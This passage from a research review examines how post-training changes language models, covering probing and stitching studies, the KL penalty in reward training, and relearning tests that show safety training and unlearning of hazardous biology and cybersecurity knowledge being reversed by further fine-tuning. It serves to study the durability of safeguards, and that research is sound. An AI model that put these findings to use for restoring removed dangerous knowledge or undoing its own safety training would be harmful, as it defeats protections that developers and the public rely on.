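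The examples that did the most harm also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But most of these examples had very short answers, such as a category label, where an assistant would normally write at length. Learning to answer briefly might make a model look more like its pretrained version without restoring any particular pretraining behaviour. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the harmful examples pushed the weights back toward their pretrained values, and found weak correlations in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

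A model's behaviour can also revert without the model returning to its pretrained distribution. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning that weakened their safety. The models' responses to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning still had a correlation above 0.77, while their responses to other prompts changed much more.

Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping the unsafe training when Gemma-2-2B's safety was within half a percentage point of its level before any safety training. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the safe answers from the safety training. In one run, the average probability per token was about 25% in the original model, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and reversal. The unsafe training used the same kind of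 conversation, which might account for part of the rise over the original model, but it doesn't easily explain why the probability was higher after longer safety training. A pull toward pretraining doesn't explain it either, since the models had returned to about their original level of safety and still assigned the safe answers a higher probability.

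## What safety post-training changes: representation or readout

After Huang and colleagues used further training to undo Gemma-2-2B's safety training, the model behaved as it had before safety training but still gave the safe answers a higher probability. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what post-training has changed inside a model. One well-known view is that post-training changes very little.

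### Two claims in one hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, and it followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne et al.), while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

This combines two claims. The knowledge claim is that post-training adds little knowledge and preserves what the model already knows. The depth claim is that post-training changes only the very end of the model's processing, affecting things such as format and style. The first claim could be true and the second false, because a model could keep all its knowledge and still process questions differently from the first layers onward.

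Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

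The program $P$ can use the model, and the model doesn't count toward its length. For example, $P$ might contain a few compressed training examples, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the test questions. Its length would then be mostly the size of the compressed examples. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on a set of school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested solved more than 30% unaided. The knowledge came from pretraining, since the best score found for Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching that 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits, whereas after post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Part of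 this drop in the length needed may reflect practice, because the post-training data included problems from the same benchmark.

The same experiments gave less support to the depth claim. Fine-tuning only the output layer required a long program and still gave poor accuracy. A few hundred bytes can be enough to adapt a model, but apparently only if they can affect more than the output layer.

### Asking a model who wrote a text

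Laubrock tested both claims inside the network, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German.

Each text's score was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". If $A$ is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, the model's sensitivity is

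$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(A)$$

where $z$ converts a probability into units of the standard normal distribution. Guessing gives 0, and a $d'$ of 1 means that the model ranks a pair correctly 76% of the time. A negative value means that it tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias toward answering "human" has no effect, since it shifts every score equally.

Linear probes detected the information easily, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The sensitivity of the models' own answers was mostly near zero and often negative. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries, and Qwen3 8B from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the fall was 0.29,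 but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so the average is a poor prediction for any single model.

To see whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. The probes lost at most 0.15 on average at the positions of the text itself, but they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In some models, including both Gemma 3 models, even new probes trained on the post-trained version recovered less information at that position than before post-training. The knowledge claim therefore holds for the model's representation of the text, but not for everything the model computes from it.

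This supports entrenchment less than it may seem, because classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes. The information is in the words the model has just read, so it would be hard to lose. True and false statements about various facts are a better test of stored knowledge. On these, post-training changed the probes' sensitivity by between −0.25 and +0.14, so most of that knowledge survived too, although nothing in post-training was meant to remove it.

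### Answers that post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock gave the models 748 pairs of true and false ones. Probes reached the highest possible sensitivity, 4.54, in every base model.

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
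| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The word "not" seems to have had no effect on how the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus represented the truth of a statement. A probe trained on their states for ordinary statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, and supervised fine-tuning corrected this. The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because those models rarely answered "True" or "False".

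The training data may explain why post-training helped with one judgment and harmed the other. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none to judge who wrote a text. Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts.

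| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New texts of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The correct labels made the chat judgments worse because the features that mark AI news tend to mark human chat messages. Across chats, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe for AI news that Laubrock had trained on the base model. The model had therefore learned to use a representation it already had, even where it was misleading.

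Under direct training pressure, the readout changed quickly, but the representation of the text hardly changed. A new readout was enough to get the training examples right, so there was again little gradient to change the representation. The fact that the representation stayed intact therefore doesn't show that it resists training.

### Combining two versions of a model

Probes can show that information is present, but not which part of the network is responsible for a changed answer. To identify that part, Laubrock used two methods that combine a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their parts are still compatible because fine-tuning started from the base model's weights.

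Model stitching combines the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. The upper layers did not determine the answer, which they should have done if post-training had changed only the final steps. Apertus had a sensitivity of 0.43 on the textbook summaries before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one, it scored 0.59. With the first 8 from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. For the negated statements, the important weights were higher up, mostly in layers 9 to 16, but still far from the output.

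The Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching adds effects of its own. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers did not produce it. Stitching is therefore good evidence that early weights matter, but weaker evidence that the change happens entirely in those weights.

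Activation patching traces a difference between the answers of two versions of a model to particular words in the prompt. The researcher runs one version and records its internal states, then runs the other and replaces its states at chosen positions in one layer with the recorded ones. If the answer changes to match the first version's, those states account for the difference.

In the authorship prompts, the question came after the text. At layer 16 of Apertus, swapping the base and fine-tuned models' states on the text changed almost nothing, while swapping their states after the text accounted for the whole difference between the models. The fine-tuned model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's states, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when given the fine-tuned model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

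The two models differed in their lower layers. In Apertus, the text states carried between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference in some of the first 12 layers, while in OLMo 2 they carried none. The pattern was reversed for negated statements, where the fine-tuned states of the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair in OLMo 2 at layer 12 but never more than 23% in Apertus. Fine-tuning had thus changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could use the improved representation.

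These results support a limited version of the knowledge claim. Post-training preserved most of the information the probes could find in the text, and by the middle of the network the difference was mainly in how the model used that information. The results count against the depth claim, because the responsible weights were in the early and middle layers and the effects went well beyond format. Stitching and patching are not independent evidence, since stitching at a layer is the same as patching every position there. The authorship results come from only two models, and Laubrock did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour.

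### Skills that pretraining never supplied

Post-training can also fail because the pretrained model lacks the ability it needs to build on. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and tested them on a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

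Allen-Zhu argues that a short post-training stage could not easily add such a skill. These experiments did not include any post-training, so the argument rests on earlier parts of the series. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on artificial mathematics problems with flawless solutions. When a model started calculating a quantity that could not yet be calculated, a probe detected the mistake in its internal states about 60% of the time, but the model continued anyway. Accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80% when the model went back a step each time the probe detected a mistake. Pretraining on the same number of tokens, but with solutions that included mistakes and their corrections, raised it to 95%.

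According to Allen-Zhu, fine-tuning a pretrained model on such corrections failed when it trained only small added matrices (LoRA), and training all the weights worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. Another part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found a similar gap in how models use facts. Models could recall a person's details but performed poorly at classifying a number in those details as even or odd unless they wrote the number out first.

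Like Laubrock's models, the error-correction models represented information that their output did not reflect. Laubrock needed only 2,000 examples to change the readout, but a readout is not always so easy to change. The difference is probably that Laubrock's models had to choose between two words, while correcting an error requires a model to break off a solution and continue in a new way.

None of this requires entrenchment as an explanation. Behaviour can stay unchanged after a short post-training because an old habit resists or because a new skill lacks a foundation. A missing skill needs more suitable training, and there is no old concept to overcome. The limit is also not absolute, since Allen-Zhu accepts that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning.

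### The shape of the representations

Other researchers measure how a model's representations change as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated how many directions a model uses. They took its final internal states for many texts and calculated the share $p_i$ of the variation that lies along each direction. The effective rank is

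$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares, using the same entropy formula that Kim and colleagues applied to memory slots. It is 4 when four directions have equal shares and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of the share.

In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with published checkpoints, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model produce already likely solutions more often, at the expense of unusual ones.

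Post-training therefore alters representations, contrary to a strict reading of the hypothesis. But the effective rank can't show whether post-training preserved any particular concept. Rotating all the states would leave the rank unchanged, even though the old readout would no longer work. Li, Agrawal and colleagues also measured only the last position of each text, and Laubrock found the largest changes at the last position of the prompt. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

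*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sequence of four fine-tuning stages that ended with safety training. Every stage lowered a normalised effective rank, and safety training took it from 0.63 to 0.58. The model's score on a task it learned afterwards fell from 64.9 to 60.7. The drop in rank conflicts with the rise that Li, Agrawal and colleagues found in fine-tuning, and because safety training came last, its effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier stages. If the result holds up, it suggests a general loss of plasticity rather than the protection of old concepts.

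### How weak pressure imitates resistance

An old habit may survive post-training simply because the training was designed to be gentle. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the usual objective for training with a reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the model may learn to exploit errors in the reward.

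Suppose there are only two possible answers. The starting model gives the old, unsafe answer with probability 0.9 and the safe one with probability 0.1. The safe answer earns a reward of 1 and the old one 0. If $q$ is the new probability of the safe answer, training maximises

$$q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{0.1} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

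Training therefore raises the log-odds of the safe answer by $1/\beta$ and then stops.

| $\beta$ | Old answer after training, if it started at 90% | Old answer after training, if it started at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 93% |
| 1 | 77% | 97% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model still prefers the unsafe answer when the objective is fully optimized, so more training steps would not help. The formula has no term for how often or how early the model learned that answer, so the remaining preference does not by itself show that the answer is entrenched. Frequency can affect the result only through the starting probability. The answer that began at 99% remains more likely after training because it started higher, although its log-odds moved by the same amount.

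The penalty's effect also depends on the choice of $\pi_0$, which is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, as the textbook notes. If fine-tuning has already made the safe answer likely, the penalty helps keep that answer likely. It preserves behavior from pretraining only to the extent that fine-tuning has left it in place.

In the general solution, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Bhalla and colleagues argue that, in practice, preference training almost certainly can't teach a behaviour that is too rare beforehand without damaging other abilities. This is another obstacle to teaching missing skills, and it has nothing to do with old concepts.

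*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied $\beta$ while training a 1-billion-weight Pythia model to summarise text. Consistent with the formula, a larger $\beta$ kept the model closer to its starting point. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, included the penalty in safety training to preserve general abilities. They rewarded models for their most confident answers, which for harmful requests were mostly refusals. Llama-3.1-8B then withstood 99.1% of attacks, up from 84.3%, so a penalty does not always prevent safer behaviour. Their models had already been through post-training, however, so the penalty was not holding them to the behaviour they had after pretraining alone.

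Developers can also reset the reference periodically, making the current model the new $\pi_0$. In the two-answer example, each reset allows another increase of $1/\beta$, so after four rounds with $\beta = 1$ the old answer's probability would fall from 90% to 14%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this on summarization. Lowering $\beta$ step by step gave better results than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference did better still, although in theory both should lead to the same final model. The study measured summary quality and did not check which old behaviors remained.

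Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, but a low learning rate or a short run can have a similar effect. Laubrock's fine-tuning on ordinary conversations used about 2% of OLMo 2's official data, passed through it once and trained only small added matrices. It left the authorship judgments close to those of the base model, whereas the official fine-tuning clearly changed them. The two runs differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to length alone. More data also doesn't guarantee more change. When Ji and colleagues safety-trained Llama2-7B, the first 1,000 examples changed the model much more than the next 9,000.

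A small share of the training data can change a model's behavior if the examples are consistent. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to show a trait such as overconfidence, and did the same for 5% of the preference data. Llama-3.1-8B picked up every trait they tried. Safety examples make up about the same share of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so the low share alone doesn't explain weak safety training. However, a model can show a trait like overconfidence in almost any answer, while it has to refuse only when a request is harmful.

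The rest of the post-training data can even make a model less safe. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3, left models easier to jailbreak than they were after supervised fine-tuning. If an unsafe behavior returns during post-training because the data reward it, we can't infer anything about pretraining from its persistence.

To distinguish entrenchment from weak pressure, researchers would have to vary $\beta$, the learning rate or the length of training for frequent and rare concepts that start with equal probabilities. If both disappear at the same setting, pressure explains the result, but if the frequent concepts take more pressure to remove, entrenchment may explain the difference. Neither of the studies that varied $\beta$ made this comparison.

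### A first language that stays active

People keep their first language active when they speak a second. The ease with which bilinguals process pairs like "tomato" and *tomate* suggests that both languages are active at once, and the German psychologist in America kept interpreting English sentences by German cues. In Laubrock's models, the older knowledge also stays active, and a new readout controls whether it reaches the answer. Persona binding, in which the post-training examples determined whether early values showed, is consistent with this account.

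Post-training is less like learning a second language in its effect on the original system. A Spanish speaker who learns English can still answer a Spanish question in Spanish. Laubrock gave the base and post-trained models the same plain prompt, without the markers of an assistant conversation, and the post-trained models still answered differently. Post-training had changed the original way of answering, not just added a second one. Bilinguals' first languages can change too, but usually slowly and through long use of the second.

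First languages and pretrained patterns also survive for different reasons. People keep their first language strong by speaking and thinking in it, and most learners don't want to lose it. A model's representation of a text can survive safety post-training because changing the readout was enough, and an unsafe answer can survive because training heavily penalized change. Either way, the model would keep the old pattern even if it had seen it late in pretraining and only a few times.

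## Suppression or erasure: what relearning tests show

A probe can find a trace of something that a model no longer includes in its answers, but the trace may not be knowledge the model could use again. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to tell memorised texts, such as a software licence, from paraphrases of them, and tested the probes on memorised texts they had not seen. In a small model trained to recite one sentence, five published unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the model still recited its memorised texts almost as well as before. Part of the signal was also unrelated to memory, since the probes' lead over a control comparison averaged 0.323 in the pretrained model and 0.188 in a network with random weights, which had memorised nothing.

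A relearning test measures something more practical, namely how much of the missing knowledge further training brings back, and how quickly.

### When a fast return means a surviving trace

Suppose a model has stopped naming an invented author, then names him again after a few more training steps. If an otherwise identical model that was never trained on text about him needs far more steps to name him, the first model's faster learning must come from something left in its weights. Without that comparison, fast relearning has at least three other explanations.

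If the new training data contains the answer, the model could be learning it afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* avoids this problem by testing only facts held out of the new training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same design in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, holding out 20% of the forgotten facts. They report that the earlier work found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

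Related knowledge can also make an answer easy to learn or guess. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, includes a writer from Kuwait City called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that knows only his birthplace already has a clue to his surname. Holding facts out doesn't remove such clues, so the test needs a control model that trained on everything except the forgotten facts and then gets the same further training.

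Finally, further training may repair a model that unlearning damaged. WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to dangerous biology and cybersecurity, offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. A damaged model that scores 20% can gain five points by becoming able to guess again. But repair can't supply a name a model never learned, so if training on unrelated text makes it produce an invented author's full name, the name must already have been in the weights.

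Scores can rise even when a model has no old knowledge to recover and no correct information to learn from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models that had seen hardly any text on dangerous biology and trained them on documents that deliberately misstated it. The models' scores on biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

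A sound test therefore needs held-out facts, a control model that never had them and a check that the rest of the model still works. The result can be the share of the lost score that further training restores:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the original model scored 90% and both the unlearned model and the control start at 10%. If the same further training raises them to 50% and 18%, $R$ is 0.5 for the unlearned model and 0.1 for the control, so the surviving trace accounts for the difference of 0.4. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this design for small models that store facts as triples, such as France–capital–Paris. The further training covers retained facts and facts new to the model, but none of the forgotten ones. For each unlearning method, the study selects the training mix that produces the most recovery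 on one half of the forgotten facts, so that a method doesn't look durable only because the test was mild.

Relearning tests also need to give each dataset the same amount of further training. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, reported that knowledge returns most when the new text is about the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR trained on each dataset for one full pass, so larger datasets provided more training steps. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

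### Sentence form matters more than topic

If topic isn't the main cause, the form of the sentences might be. Yoon and colleagues tested this with a Llama-2 model that had trained on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 TOFU authors and then unlearned ten of those authors. They compared two sets of further training data to see what would bring back the ten full names. One set asked different questions about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember.

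They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits $d$ that turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the data with the same question and 0.23 for the data with the same people. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the same-question data brought the names back within a few updates, while training on the same-people data never did. If the new data had taught the answers, the opposite would have happened, because only the same-people data contained the forgotten names.

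Yoon and colleagues explain the result by splitting each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). During unlearning, the loss on the template rose much more than the loss on the name. The model had mostly lost the usual opening of the answer. Further training on similar sentences restored that opening, and the model then produced the name. Of the four grades of change, this unlearning was mainly a change to the readout.

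GPT-4o then reworded the questions before unlearning, so that no single template dominated. The losses on the template and the name became about equal, and after 50 steps of unlearning, further training on the same-question data no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember. Its answers about the other authors scored 0.41 for how well they matched the correct ones, compared with 0.10 without rewording. However, rewording protects against exactly the kind of further training used in this test, so other data might still revive the names.

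They also compared unlearning with safety training methods such as direct preference optimization and found that the effects of safety training were far easier to reverse than those of unlearning, as one would expect of training that only teaches a new reply.

### Forecasting recovery from inside the model

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether internal traces predict how much a model will recover. They examined 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors by one of eight methods. Their measure, J-Access, covers only questions to which the model no longer gives the author's name. For these, they translate the states in the middle and upper layers into scores for words, using a linear approximation of the layers still to come. If part of the name ranks among the top ten words anywhere in those layers, it counts as accessible. With $A$ as the share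 of questions for which this happens, the score is

$$J = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

A score of 1 means the names are as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means they are no more accessible than in a model that never trained on those authors.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the never-trained model. Scores varied widely by method. Two of the methods teach a model to answer "I don't know". The one that uses ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 1.00, so by this measure it typically removed nothing. The one based on direct preference optimization had a median of 0.59. Models trained with NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, had a median of 0.00.

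Song and colleagues then trained a subset of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, tested them on the others, and did the same with a never-trained model for comparison. They counted an answer as revived if it regained at least half of the original model's overlap with the correct text, and calculated excess revival by subtracting the never-trained model's revival rate. J-Access before the further training correlated at 0.35 with excess revival and at −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery. Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful, the correlation with excess revival was only 0.18.

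The measure couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it identified the one that returned 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning closes a retrieval route that many facts share, so further training on a few authors reopens it for the rest. This idea comes from earlier studies and their own experiments don't test it, but it fits both the measure's failure to predict single facts and the effect of sentence form. A simpler possibility is that the signal for a single fact is too noisy to predict whether that fact will return.

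When the researchers added a penalty on the internal score, J-Access, to the unlearning loss, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of revived answers rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty seems to have made the names harder for J-Access to detect without removing them. A measure based on activation patching was much better at distinguishing models whose answers could be revived from those whose answers mostly couldn't. With one method that combines gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest, 80% of answers came back in models where patching still detected the knowledge, compared with 2.5% in models where it mostly didn't. Approximate unlearning can therefore come close to erasure, at least for facts that a model learned in fine-tuning.

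### Why a larger internal change can go with more recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked at the weights instead. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of $n$ texts, they average the squared gradient of the loss:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Elastic weight consolidation uses the same quantity to estimate which weights matter for an earlier task. TRIAGE calculates it before and after unlearning and reports the change separately for the forgotten topic, related material and general text. Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP material by different methods, then gave 11 of these models a fixed amount of further training.

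| Unlearning methods | Internal change, forgotten topic | Internal change, general text | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | below 0.1% | below 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6% to 8% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 3% to 14% | 11% to 15% | 0 to 1.2 |

Across the 11 models, the change on the forgotten topic had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. Models that had lost more accuracy had more to regain, so this correlation doesn't show that deeper changes are less durable. RMU and Adaptive-RMU had cut accuracy on the forgotten topic by about half, while DPO had cut it by only 9%. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had hardly changed the model's answers, which left little to regain. Dividing each gain by the loss before it, as $R$ does, would remove much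 of this effect.

The models in the last row recovered almost nothing, but this is not evidence of erasure, because unlearning had also wrecked their performance on general questions.

### Changes that training reverses slowly

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why recovery is usually so quick. They split the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. According to a simplified, linear analysis, the share of the change along direction $k$ that further training reverses is

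$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of training steps and $c$ a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, training reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and the share is only 3%.

Their method removes the dominant directions from the model's internal states before calculating the unlearning loss, so that more of the change falls on the minor ones. They added it to RMU, which pushes internal states toward a random direction, and to a combination of MLP Breaking and CIR. The original model got 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions right.

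| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after further training | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 25.1 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR with minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

The method hardly helped RMU on its own. With the other techniques, it cut the gain from 17.0 points to 5.7, but the model without it began below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost five points of that model's gain may only be a return to guessing. The model without the method ended 12.2 points above chance and the model with it ended 6.6 points above, so by this measure the method roughly halved the recovery.

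The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after further training was 37.6%, no better than without the method.

### Models that never learned the material

Data filtering produces the kind of model that unlearning is meant to imitate. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the resulting model showed no visible loss of general ability. For comparison, they took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal states on a topic.

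Circuit breaking and data filtering both kept scores on the biology questions low at first. The researchers then trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. The circuit-broken model's scores quickly rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This comparison addresses all three rival explanations fairly well. Because the text was unrelated and the same training did not improve the filtered models, the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge.

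The filtered models also resisted further training on the topic itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier post-training defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Learning this material from scratch is evidently slow, so an unlearned model that recovers it in a few steps is unlikely to be learning it anew.

But a filtered model is an imperfect control, because a filter that removes 8% of all documents to catch a narrow topic also removes a lot of harmless biology. Without that related knowledge, the filtered model learns the dangerous material more slowly, which exaggerates the head start of any model that unlearned only that material. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, so they lacked the facts but could still understand text about them.

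Filtering pretraining data may work better for knowledge than for dispositions such as toxicity. In the experiments with 4chan posts, preference training reduced toxicity most in models pretrained on a moderate amount of toxic text, but nobody tested whether the toxicity would return.

Comparisons with models that never trained on the forgotten material can also support different conclusions about the same unlearning methods. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made image generators forget the digit 1 or male faces, trained them briefly on 20 of the forgotten images, and counted how often such images reappeared. They divided the increase by the increase in a model that had never trained on such images before receiving the same brief training. A ratio above 1 suggests that a trace of the forgotten concept survived unlearning.

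The four methods that Mandal and Gottwald tested on faces scored between 1.33 and 1.53 there, and between 0.26 and 0.29 on digits. Each value comes from a single run with 128 generated images, but the gap between the datasets is large. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit models had truly forgotten. A simpler reading of the low scores is that unlearning left an obstacle to relearning, because a model that had merely lost the digit should learn it about as fast as one that never had it, and score close to 1. Gradient ascent scored 0 on digits, but that model no longer generated recognisable images of anything.

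### Does frequent or early knowledge return faster?

None of these studies compares frequent facts with rare ones, or facts learned early in pretraining with those learned late. No published experiment seems to have unlearned the facts in either comparison to the same level and then measured how fast each kind returns. The prediction that frequent or early knowledge comes back faster is therefore untested.

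Existing results only hint at whether frequent material returns sooner after unlearning. In the invented biographies of Krishnan and colleagues, more of the details about frequently mentioned people survived unlearning by gradient ascent, so those details might also return sooner. Feng and colleagues found that material a model already knew well after pretraining resisted forgetting more, but they didn't measure how quickly forgotten material returned. In the speech models that switched from German to French, more German training left a larger trace only up to a point. The failed forecast for single facts in TOFU doesn't show whether frequency matters either, because the benchmark has the same number of questions about every author.

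A direct test would also have to distinguish a remaining trace of the original fact from ease of learning. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained models further on documents with updated facts. The models learned new facts about frequently mentioned entities, at least for a while, but learned little about rare ones. A frequent fact could therefore return quickly even after complete erasure, because the model easily learns anything about the country or person involved.

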